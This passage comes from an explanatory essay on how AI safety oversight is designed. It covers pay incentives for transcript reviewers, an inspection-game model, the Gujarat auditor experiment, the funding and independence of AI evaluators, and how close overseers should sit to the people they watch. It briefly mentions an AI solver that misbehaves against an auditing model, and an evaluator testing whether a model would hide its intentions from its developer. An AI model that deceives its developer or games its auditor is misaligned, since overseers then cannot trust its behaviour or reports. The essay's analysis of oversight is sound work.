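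Money had a clearer effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). When people could ask an AI for advice, financial stakes made them ask less often and answer correctly more often. But they were still less willing to say "I don't know" than people without access to AI. This reluctance matters for a desk that wants reviewers to pass on doubtful cases instead of guessing.

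Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, varied the quality of the AI instead of the pay. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Some received advice from an AI that was right about 85% of the time, and others from one that was right about 75%. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, while those with the better AI spent about 19.

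Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI made recruiters less accurate, but the evidence is weak. Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters chose correctly 75.4% of the time with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. That difference could easily be chance, though a measure that included the recruiters' confidence showed a somewhat clearer gap. The better AI alone would have been more accurate than either group. The two groups also read differently worded descriptions of their AI, so the stated accuracy may not explain the difference in effort. The study supports the idea that people try less hard when they think an AI is good, but it is poor evidence for deploying a worse one.

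If people relax when an AI seems reliable, an employer could concentrate their effort on cases where the AI seems unsure. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. They recommend automating those cases and sending the uncertain ones to people. At a review desk, this would save a lot of reading but would miss every failure that the AI confidently judged safe. Putting some seeded failures among apparently safe transcripts would give reviewers a reason to keep looking there.

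None of these experiments paid reviewers for catching planted failures in a stream where failures were rare. Pay can only reward effort, and the study of radiologists suggests that some misses have other causes. Because planted failures alone may raise the catch rate, a desk could add them first and introduce the bonus some weeks later, to see how much more the bonus raises it.

### Side effects of bonuses

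A bonus for caught seeds rewards over-flagging. A reviewer who flagged every transcript without reading it would earn $200 × 0.02 = $4 per transcript, while an attentive reviewer earns $3.20 and spends $2 worth of effort. The desk could deduct money for each sound transcript a reviewer flags, and any deduction above about $4.08 would make blind flagging unprofitable. With a $5 deduction, an attentive reviewer who wrongly flags 2% of sound transcripts loses only about 10 cents per transcript. A much larger deduction might stop her from flagging transcripts that worry her but that she cannot prove are wrong.

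Bonuses can also draw effort away from work that nobody measures. In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 theory, when tasks compete for a worker's attention, a strong reward for the measurable ones leads her to neglect the rest. A flat wage can then be better than a bonus. At the desk, a reviewer might hunt for seeds but stop writing clear explanations for the engineers or mentioning odd patterns that break no rule. She might also ignore any kind of failure that the desk never seeds.

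The desk can reduce this risk by seeding many kinds of failure and changing the mix often. It could also separate the jobs, as Holmström and Milgrom suggest, so that some people read transcripts for a bonus and others investigate unusual patterns for a salary. If most of a reviewer's value comes from open-ended investigation, a large bonus for catching seeded failures is probably a mistake.

Quotas for finished transcripts work against a bonus for careful reading. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, people whose bonus depended on the AI's confidence reported more mental effort and finished about 7% fewer images than those on a flat reward. If the desk's workload grew until attentive reading cost a reviewer $4 per transcript instead of $2, the seed bonus would have to double to $400. Slightly faster reading might do little harm if, as *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026)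 assumes, each extra bit of checking finds fewer errors than the last. A desk can test this by comparing catch rates under different quotas before it chooses one.

Finally, bonuses may weaken people's own motivation to do the job well. In the research that Holstein and colleagues review, money generally improves performance, but mainly on tasks where more effort leads to better results, and its effect depends on how interesting the worker finds the task. One study in the review found that working with AI can itself reduce people's intrinsic motivation, though it often improves their output. A reviewer who took the job because she cares about safety might see the seeds as a sign of distrust. The desk could explain the seeds to reviewers and give feedback on catching them before tying any money to it. If catch rates are already high, the desk may not need a bonus.

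### The inspection game

The calculations so far treat the failure rate as fixed. An AI that makes honest mistakes will make them whether or not anyone is watching, but a person or company that breaks rules may adjust to the chance of getting caught. Game theorists model this with the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and an inspector decides whether to spend resources on checking.

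Suppose an outside contractor supplies the company's AI agents. Each time the contractor skips a safety check, it saves $500 but causes a serious failure, and it pays a $1,000 penalty if a reviewer catches the failure. Reviewers earn $800 per proven catch. If more than one transcript in 200 contained a failure, every reviewer would gain by reading attentively. They would catch 80% of failures, and the contractor would stop skipping checks. But if failures then became rarer than one in 200, attentive reading would no longer be worth the effort, so every reviewer would skim. The contractor would face only a 30% chance of a penalty and would start skipping checks again.

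The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that both sides act unpredictably and neither can gain by changing its behaviour. Failures occur in exactly one transcript in 200, the rate at which reviewers do equally well by reading attentively or skimming. Reviewers read attentively 40% of the time, which gives an overall catch rate of 50% and makes the contractor's expected penalty equal to the $500 it saves.

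This leads to the odd prediction that each side's incentives determine what the other side does. Raising the contractor's penalty to $1,250 leaves its violation rate at one in 200. Instead, reviewers read attentively only 20% of the time, because a catch rate of 40% is now enough to make the contractor indifferent between violating and complying. Raising the reviewers' bonus to $1,600 halves the violation rate to one in 400 but leaves the amount of attentive reading unchanged.

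*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern for one AI model that solves problems and another that audits it. The auditor's rewards and costs determine how often the solver misbehaves, and the solver's penalties determine how often the auditor checks. This applies even if neither model reasons about rewards, because "incentive" here means only that training makes some behaviour more likely.

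Reviewers earn a seed bonus even when the contractor behaves, so a bonus slightly above $200 keeps them reading attentively and catching 80% of failures. The contractor then expects an $800 penalty for a $500 saving, so it stops cutting corners. This agrees with a result in the paper by Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, in which full compliance under constant auditing is stable only if auditing costs the auditor nothing overall and the penalty is large enough.

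People follow the theory only partly. In laboratory experiments, the sociologist Heiko Rauhut let participants steal money from one another and pay to inspect one another. Harsher penalties reduced inspection, as the model predicts, but they also reduced theft, which the model does not predict. People seem to respond directly to a threat against themselves, even when the other side's response should in theory cancel it out. A company should therefore not assume that higher penalties are useless, but it should check whether its reviewers relax once the penalties rise.

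The model fits best when both sides meet repeatedly, can learn roughly how the other behaves, and can adapt. It might fit a contractor that sees how often its failures are penalised, or an AI system that keeps training against its auditor, though behaviour in that case need not settle at the equilibrium. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues therefore kept adjusting both AI models' rewards during training, and report up to 52% fewer hallucinations on programming tasks. The model fits poorly when an AI agent misreads one refund request in 200. Inspection does not change how often it makes this mistake, so a higher bonus should make reviewers read more carefully but leave the agent's failure rate unchanged.

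## Choosing who hires and pays an evaluator

A company usually wants the reviewers on its own payroll to find failures, but a developer paying an outside evaluator would rather have a clean report. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers changed who hired and paid pollution auditors and then checked the auditors' figures.

### The Gujarat experiment

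Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Auditors must renew their certification every two years and can lose it for filing inaccurate reports. But auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), well below the cost of taking the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

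Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants, and they randomly placed about half of them in a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- Assignment: the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
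- Central payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Back-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed the same.

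Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than readings far below or above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, to roughly 6%. Plants also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

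Some audit firms worked under both the old and new systems, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come just from selecting more honest firms. This is encouraging because the psychologist Max Bazerman and his co-authors had argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

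The experiment cannot separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every plant in the system got all of them. The auditors may have reported honestly because plants could no longer dismiss them, because they feared back-checks, or because the higher fee gave them more to lose. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, but that evidence does not come from random assignment.

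They also expect the parts to depend on one another, so copying only the central pool might not produce the same results. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a side payment from the plant. A reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not randomly assigned. And even an assigned auditor has a reason not to measure if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring.

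AI evaluation differs in ways that could weaken the effect. A second team can measure the same chimney a few days later, but an AI evaluator's most important finding may be a judgement, such as whether a model would hide its intentions from its developer. A second evaluator could repeat the tests on a saved copy of the model and still honestly disagree about what the results mean. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. More truthful AI reports will not change what developers do unless somebody acts on them.

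### Factory audits and Boeing

Evidence from private factory auditing is consistent with the Gujarat result. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found that auditors of factories supplying international brands reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Buyers have more reason to want problems found, which may explain the difference, but the payer was not assigned at random, so the factories that paid may also have differed in other ways.

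The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees carry out some certification work on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, and the regulator does not have to hire thousands of engineers, but Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress kept this arrangement but passed a 2020 law that gave the FAA the power to approve the individual employees who do this work and prohibited their supervisors from interfering with it. The crashes had several causes, so they don't show how much harm Boeing's control over these employees did, but the reform shows that a regulator can take over part of the hiring decision while the company still pays the salaries.

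### The price of an unwelcome report

Suppose the review desk's company asks the contractor that supplies its AI agents for a yearly safety report on them, and the contractor chooses and pays the evaluator. The evaluator makes a profit of $20,000 a year from this work and hopes to keep it for five more years. A critical report would reduce its chance of keeping the client from 90% to 40%. An evaluator who cares only about money will report honestly if:

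r × L ≥ d × V

V is the future profit at stake, d is how much a critical report lowers the chance of keeping it, r is the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and L is what the evaluator would then lose. Here d × V is 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000. If r is 20%, the share of readings that the Gujarat researchers back-checked, L must be at least $50,000 / 0.2 = $250,000.

Now suppose the evaluator's parent company also sells consulting to the contractor, worth $1 million in future profit, and a critical report lowers the chance of keeping that business by ten percentage points. That puts another $100,000 at risk, so L must be at least $750,000. A central fund that assigned and paid the evaluator would remove the first $50,000 but not the $100,000 from consulting, so L would still have to be $500,000. Changing who pays for an evaluation therefore does little to reduce the incentive created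 by an evaluator's other business with the developer.

Some evidence for this comes from credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies. Investors pay one agency, and the companies that issue the debt pay the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

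*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides most of the funding. The study could only map what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed some financial ties.

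OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either in money or by subsidising their use of its models, and some decline. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that no payment depends on an assessment's results. This rules out the most direct bribe, a higher fee for a clean report, but it does not cover the assessor's next contract, worth $50,000 in the example above.

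A measure meant to protect trade secrets may make evaluators more dependent on a single client. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and that one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An evaluator that depended on fees would then have only one developer paying it.

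METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do and how they might cause serious harm, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR assessed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. So Anthropic cannot punish METR by withholding a fee, but METR still needs donors.

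Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that this funding has ties of its own. He found the same names recurring across the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which include METR. One METR board member, for example, used to advise Transluce, another evaluator. Many of the twelve grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose priorities include risks from advanced AI. Other critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, object to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

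These ties don't show that anyone has softened a finding, and they don't all encourage the same conclusions. A donor who fears AI might prefer evaluators who find dangers, while a donor who has invested in a developer might prefer reassurance. Bak-Coleman dismisses the idea that AI could destroy humanity, so he disagrees with many of these organisations about more than their funding. But the weakness he identifies is real. If the same few donors support most evaluators, one donor's change of mind could affect many evaluators at once, and evaluators who share friends and assumptions may overlook the same things.

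### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture acquired, will lead the work. It will look for ways to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess whether they behave as their developers intend, and test their safeguards. Anthropic will pay for the work directly.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the money as funding for evaluation capacity, whereas Accenture describes it as investment in AI safety, which could include much besides evaluation. Because the figure is an expected investment rather than a contract price, it does not show how much Accenture will earn from Anthropic. Spread evenly, $1 billion would be $200 million a year,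 or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

A firm of Accenture's size could easily survive losing an evaluation contract, which may make it harder to intimidate than a small nonprofit with one paying client. Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers, so it could gain from a reputation for rigour. The greater worry is its other business with Anthropic. The companies announced a commercial partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group. Anthropic describes the partnership's first product as a way for large companies to adopt AI in software development, centred on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code.

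If Faculty's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe for some business uses, they would be criticising a product that their parent company, Accenture, helps to sell. They might report the finding anyway, and Faculty's staff may have no role in the sales. But Accenture's senior managers would have a reason to care how the report was worded, and they can influence Faculty's budget and its staff's careers.

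On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Under its three minimum requirements for independence, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The letter does not forbid a developer from paying for an evaluation, so Anthropic's direct payment could be acceptable, but the commercial partnership appears to break the second requirement. Some of the Forum's members might compete with Accenture for this kind of work and would benefit from a strict rule, but that does not make the rule a bad one.

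Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for evaluations because it considers them important and urgent. It says that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic plans to try different arrangements with different evaluators until a better system exists, and is discussing pilots in which METR and others would use their own funding.

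This reasonably explains why Anthropic is paying an evaluator, but not why it chose a business partner. A developer that has to pay can still hire a firm it has no other dealings with. Anthropic says it values Accenture because the firm understands how businesses use AI in practice. That knowledge comes partly from selling and deploying AI, so it may be hard to find a firm that has it without similar conflicts. An evaluator whose main job is to check Anthropic's internal safety practices would need that knowledge less.

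### Shares and takeover offers

Evaluators can also have a personal stake in a developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many people with the right skills have worked for AI companies and received shares that they cannot sell for some time. An evaluator who holds $500,000 of a developer's shares would lose $15,000 if her report lowered their value by 3%, even if nobody threatened her and no matter who paid her salary.

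If an evaluator owns shares in the developer she evaluates, disclosing them lets readers of the report allow for possible bias, but she could still lose money if the report is damaging. The simplest remedy is to assign her to a different developer, though this may not fully remove the conflict, because a damaging report on a rival could raise the value of her shares. An evaluation team could require people to sell the shares they can and keep those with large remaining holdings away from both the developer and its closest competitors, but a small team may not have enough specialists to do this.

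An evaluator's owners may also hope to sell the organisation to a developer. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but owners who might want such an offer later have a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer. A contract could rule out a sale to the developer for several years after the evaluation. Evaluators who may later take jobs with a developer have a similar reason to please it.

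### Independence rules

Financial auditing shows how the law can limit conflicts of interest even when clients pay their auditors. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body outside the audit firms that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. The Act also restricts the other services auditors may sell to companies they audit. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron before Enron collapsed. Under a similar rule for AI, a firm in Accenture's position might have to choose between evaluating a developer and doing other business with it.

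Rules for AI evaluators are less developed. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers whose models could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026). Free access lowers the cost of an evaluation, but someone still has to pay the evaluators. In September 2026, several American developers signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

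Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes more detailed rules. Large developers would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator regularly. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer and would have to certify its independence, which might mean disclosing its funding, shareholdings, board seats and staff's employment. A government agency could intervene if the evaluator was not disinterested enough. The Framework also warns about "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the least demanding evaluator. To counter this, government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign highly rated ones to developers.

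The Framework's test for conflicts of interest applies only to major conflicts of the individuals who conduct the review, while the open letter's test covers the whole organisation's business with the developer. Faculty's evaluators could perhaps pass the first test even though Accenture fails the second. To prevent pressure from an evaluator's parent company, a regulator would need a rule that covers the organisation.

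Random assignment also needs several evaluators who can do the same job. The Gujarat researchers could draw on dozens of audit firms. The Forum has only twelve members, and they have different specialities. So a developer that needs a test of biological risks may have just two or three candidates, and could try to stay on good terms with all of them.

### Who can dismiss the evaluator

The sources of funding differ most in who can end an evaluator's work after a report that the developer dislikes.

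| Who pays | Who can dismiss the evaluator | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The evaluator softens findings to win the next contract |
| A pooled levy on developers | The fund's managers | Developers gain influence over the fund or stop contributing |
| Philanthropy | The donors | A few donors shape most of the field, and some may have stakes in developers |
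| Government | The responsible agency, or the legislature through its budget | A new administration loses interest or favours a developer |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer ignores harms that its policies do not cover |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay assessors. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated in 2025 at about $10 million to $50 million. That is far below the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation capacity, so the rate might need to be higher if embedded evaluation became common. Voluntary contributors could also threaten to leave after a harsh report, which a compulsory levy would prevent. The Gujarat experiment does not show whether such a fund would stay independent, because the researchers raised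 the money for its central pool themselves.

A government could fund evaluators or do the work itself. Anthropic's Framework suggests that a capable agency could eventually replace private evaluators. Such an agency would not need repeat business from developers, but it would depend on political support. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", so American evaluators could not safely rely on federal money alone.

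Insurers have a direct reason to want accurate assessments, because they pay when something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie point to the German inspection associations known as TÜV, which grew out of a group that business owners founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. They suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to AI companies that undergo credible assessments. But boiler explosions are local, while a serious AI failure could affect many countries at once and cost more than any insurer could pay. Without clear liability laws, developers may also face too little liability to need insurance.

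A developer that controls access to its models and offices can get rid of an evaluator, whoever pays. Anthropic cannot cut METR's funding, but as long as access is voluntary it can decline to work with METR again. Developers can also have control over who is on an evaluator's team. OpenAI can often approve the individual members of its assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article from a magazine whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. At Boeing, Congress gave the power to approve individual staff to the regulator. Plants in Gujarat had to accept the auditor assigned to them, and a pooled fund for AI would need a similar legal requirement to have the same effect.

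Where no such fund or law exists, a contract can still limit the developer's power. The developer could pay several years' fees into an account it does not control, give up the right to cancel, and let its customers or an independent body choose the evaluator from a list of qualified firms. In the contractor example, a guaranteed three-year term would leave only the last two of the five years at risk. This would reduce the future profit at stake from $100,000 to $40,000, and the loss needed to keep the evaluator honest from $250,000 to $100,000. The pressure would return as the term neared its end, unless the contract ruled out renewal.

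## How close overseers should be to the people they watch

An evaluator whom the developer cannot fire may still hesitate to report someone she has lunch with every day, but she may also have learned of the problem over one of those lunches. Governments have argued for centuries about whether officials serve a place better or worse when they have ties to it, and some of the research on that question also applies to people who oversee AI systems.

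### Four kinds of closeness

An overseer's ties to the people she watches are called local embedding. The term covers four things that often come together, although an organisation can control them separately:

- Shared workplace: she works in their building or on their internal systems, and hears about problems before anyone writes them down.
- Shared social circle: her friends, partner or housemates work there. AI safety is a small field, and METR's critics object partly to its ties to Anthropic's staff.
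- Shared background: she trained or worked in the same places. She knows the jargon and the usual shortcuts, but she may also take the same risks for granted.
- Dependence on the same community: she needs something from it, such as a reference or her next job.

An overseer can be close to the people she watches in some ways but not others. For example, an auditor could spend a month in a company's offices without knowing anyone there, or hope for a job at a company she has never visited. Sharing a workplace and background with the people she watches mostly helps an overseer find failures. Being friends with them or depending on them mostly makes failures harder to report, though a friend may also tell her things a stranger wouldn't hear. Someone designing an oversight team should therefore try to keep the shared workplace and background while limiting friendships and dependence.

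### What closeness gains and costs

Overseers who are closer to the people they watch tend to have better access and catch more failures, but report a smaller share of what they catch. Take the contractor that supplies the review desk's AI agents, and suppose its safety practices fail 20 times a year. An outsider who works from documents the contractor sends her sees 30% of the failures and reports 95% of those, which is 28.5% of the total (0.30 × 0.95), or 5.7 a year. An insider with a desk at the contractor sees 80% and reports 70% of those, which is 56% of the total, or 11.2 a year. The insider would report fewer failures than the outsider only if she reported less than about 36% of what she saw (0.285 ÷ 0.80).

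An average report rate can hide a low rate for serious failures, even when the margin looks comfortable, as it does here. Suppose four of the 20 failures are serious, and the insider, who likes her colleagues, reports 81% of the minor failures she sees but only 25% of the serious ones. Her overall report rate is still about 70%, but she reports an average of only 0.8 serious failures a year, compared with 1.1 for the outsider. If serious failures matter most, the principal needs to know the report rate for them specifically.

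To estimate what share of serious findings reach the final report with their meaning intact, the principal can have overseers log each finding when they first notice it, in a record that neither the watched team nor the overseers' managers can edit. The principal can later compare the log with the report. The resulting estimate is an upper limit, because an overseer who intends to keep quiet about a finding may not log it at all.

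### Officials and lenders in India

Much of the best evidence on shared background comes from the Indian Administrative Service. Its officials, who number fewer than 5,000, run district administrations and head government departments. The service assigns each recruit to a state for life. At most a third of a state's officers may come from that state, partly because governments have long feared that local officials will serve local elites. Imperial China likewise barred high officials from serving in their own provinces.

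*Local Embeddedness and Bureaucratic Performance* (Bhavnani and Lee, 2017) examined whether districts with more home-state officers gained more public services between 1991 and 2001. Experienced officers can lobby for the postings they want, so the study relied on new recruits, whom states often assign to districts by alphabetical order or serial number. Raising the share of home-state officers by 27 percentage points (one standard deviation) increased the share of villages with a high school by 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 13%, or about eight more schools per decade in a typical district. Home-state officers had no clear effect on telephone lines, which they did not control, so general economic growth is less likely to explain the extra schools.

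The benefit appeared only in districts with high literacy and newspaper circulation. Where fewer than about 20% of people could read, home-state officers made no detectable difference. Bhavnani and Lee think informed voters pressure politicians, who can transfer a poorly performing officer to a less attractive post. This is plausible, but literacy did not vary at random, so something else about those districts might explain the pattern.

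Closeness also helped in lending. *Cultural proximity and loan outcomes* (Fisman, Paravisini and Vig, 2017) studied an Indian bank that rotated its loan officers, so a borrower might deal with an officer of her own religion or caste at one time and an outsider at another. Borrowers matched with an officer from their own group received more credit and put up less collateral. They also repaid more reliably, even after that officer had left. Favouritism should have led to more defaults, so the paper attributes the results mainly to better information about borrowers.

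Not everyone gets this benefit. In an American Economic Association summary (2017), Fisman points out that borrowers from minority groups are less likely to meet an officer from their own group. An evaluation team hired mostly from one developer might have a similar problem, because it would understand that developer's methods much better than other developers' methods.

Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2021), in *Organization of the State*, studied the same civil service as Bhavnani and Lee and found that home postings did harm. They asked 831 senior people in government, politics, business, the media and civil society to rate nearly 1,500 officers on a five-point scale. Better recruits are more likely to get a home posting, so simply comparing officers posted at home with those posted elsewhere would be misleading. But a recruit is also much more likely to get one if she happens to be the only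 recruit from her state and caste category that year, and the researchers used this luck to isolate the effect of the posting.

Home-state officers scored 0.28 points lower on effectiveness than outsiders, about half the gap between officers who had faced suspension and those who had not. The largest difference, 0.48 points, was in withstanding illegitimate political pressure. The harm was concentrated in states with above-average corruption, where home-state officers did even worse when their intake included more colleagues from the same home state. In less corrupt states, they did slightly better than outsiders, if anything.

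These ratings are opinions, and the official records support them only in part. Between 1980 and 2019, home-state officers were no more likely than others to be suspended on average, but in the more corrupt states they were more likely. The comparison covers only 14 states, which differ in many ways besides corruption. *Social Proximity and Bureaucrat Performance* (Xu, Bertrand and Burgess, 2018), an earlier version of the study, suggests one way local ties could do harm. Despite their lower ratings, home-state officers won more promotions late in their careers, and new heads of state governments favoured officers from their own home districts. Officers who hope for such favour have a reason not to upset local politicians.

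### Why the results differ

Both studies of Indian officials suggest that local ties help where misconduct is likely to have consequences, so the studies agree more than they first appear to. Bhavnani and Lee found that local ties helped where voters were well informed, and Xu and colleagues found that they did harm where corruption was common.

The tasks also differed. High schools are easy to count, and a bank soon learns when a borrower stops paying. Bhavnani and Lee warn that local ties may help less with things that are harder to observe, such as teaching quality. They studied mostly junior officers in the districts, whereas Xu and colleagues covered whole careers, including senior posts with more discretion. In the more corrupt states, home-state officers fell furthest behind in the highest pay band.

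An overseer's silence is also hard to observe, and she has to pass on information that the people around her may want to keep quiet. Building schools and lending mostly don't require this, because villagers want schools, and a bank and an honest borrower both want a loan that the borrower can repay. Of everything these studies measured, the ability to withstand pressure is probably closest to an overseer's report rate, and home-state officers did worst on it.

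This research supports using overseers who know the developer well, provided that someone outside can find out whether they are reporting honestly. Back-checks can show this for a review desk. When nobody repeats an evaluation and nobody outside the developer reads the report, outsiders have little way to tell, much as with an official posted to a district without newspapers.

### Resident bank examiners in New York

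The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) supervises several of the largest American banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some of its staff had offices inside those banks. In 2009, its president, William Dudley, commissioned David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to examine how it supervised banks. Beim interviewed dozens of employees on the understanding that his results would remain secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica.

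Beim found that examiners often saw problems but did little about them. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports that many were reluctant to press banks to change, and were demoralised when a bank complained about them and their senior managers seemed not to support them. Some employees blamed the deference on a lack of seniority and training. Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), another reprint of the ProPublica article, describes how managers weakened findings by insisting on consensus and requiring several layers of vetting, which one supervisor called regulatory capture.

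Much of the softening happened within the New York Fed's own hierarchy, so the location of examiners' offices inside the banks may not fully explain it. Examiners feared contradicting their bosses as well as the banks. Beim could not tell from his interviews how much the location mattered, because he would have needed to compare resident examiners with similar ones who worked elsewhere.

In 2012, Carmen Segarra, an examiner on the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues. The New York Fed dismissed her that year. ProPublica reported on the recordings in September 2014, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing about them two months later. The Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture* (2015) is the record of that hearing. In it, one senator summarised the recordings as showing that Segarra's supervisors wanted findings softened to avoid displeasing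 the bank. Senators questioned William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, about a deal between Goldman Sachs and the Spanish bank Santander, which Michael Silva, the head of Segarra's team, had described as "legal but shady".

Dudley replied that journalists had released only about ten minutes of 46 hours of recordings, and that he could not judge whether those minutes were typical. He also said his staff had vetted the Santander deal thoroughly. The Spanish regulator had no objection, the New York Fed's lawyers considered the deal legal, and Goldman Sachs had to correct any impression that the Fed had approved it.

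Dudley was right that ten minutes cannot show how often supervisors softened findings. But Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that good work in the remaining hours would not excuse overruling examiners who had found problems. Dudley's account of the Santander deal reasonably defends the decision to let it go ahead, but is less informative about whether examiners who disagreed could get their concerns to the people deciding.

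Another Senate investigation had revealed that Credit Suisse employees helped Americans hide money in secret offshore accounts. At the hearing, Senator Jeff Merkley asked why regulators who were at the bank every day had missed this. Dudley answered that his examiners focused on whether banks were financially sound and had never devoted many resources to tax evasion. He saw their role as closer to a fire warden's than a police officer's. Working inside a company helps overseers notice only what they have the time and instructions to look for.

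A fire warden can expect some cooperation because the building's owner does not want a fire either, while someone investigating misconduct can expect people to hide it. An embedded evaluator at an AI developer may have to do both kinds of work, helping engineers fix a weak safeguard one week and telling the public that the developer ignored a warning the next. An evaluator who does both may avoid investigating or reporting misconduct to protect the relationships she needs for working with the engineers.

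Dudley told the senators that the New York Fed had carried out the vast majority of Beim's recommendations. It moved senior staff to the front line and made speaking up a factor in examiners' annual appraisals. Examiners had to spend more time at headquarters and still moved to another bank after three to five years. A committee from across the Federal Reserve System, with only three of its 16 members from New York, took over the most important supervisory decisions.

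Dudley argued that the public should judge these efforts by the strength of the banks, which had more than doubled their highest-quality capital since 2009. But he also credited new capital rules and stress tests for that improvement, so it is weak evidence that examiners had become more candid. Segarra made her recordings three years after Beim's report, which suggests the early changes had not solved the problem. Better evidence would be a comparison of the share of examiners' original findings that reached the final decision-makers before and after the reforms.

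### Keeping the information while limiting the ties

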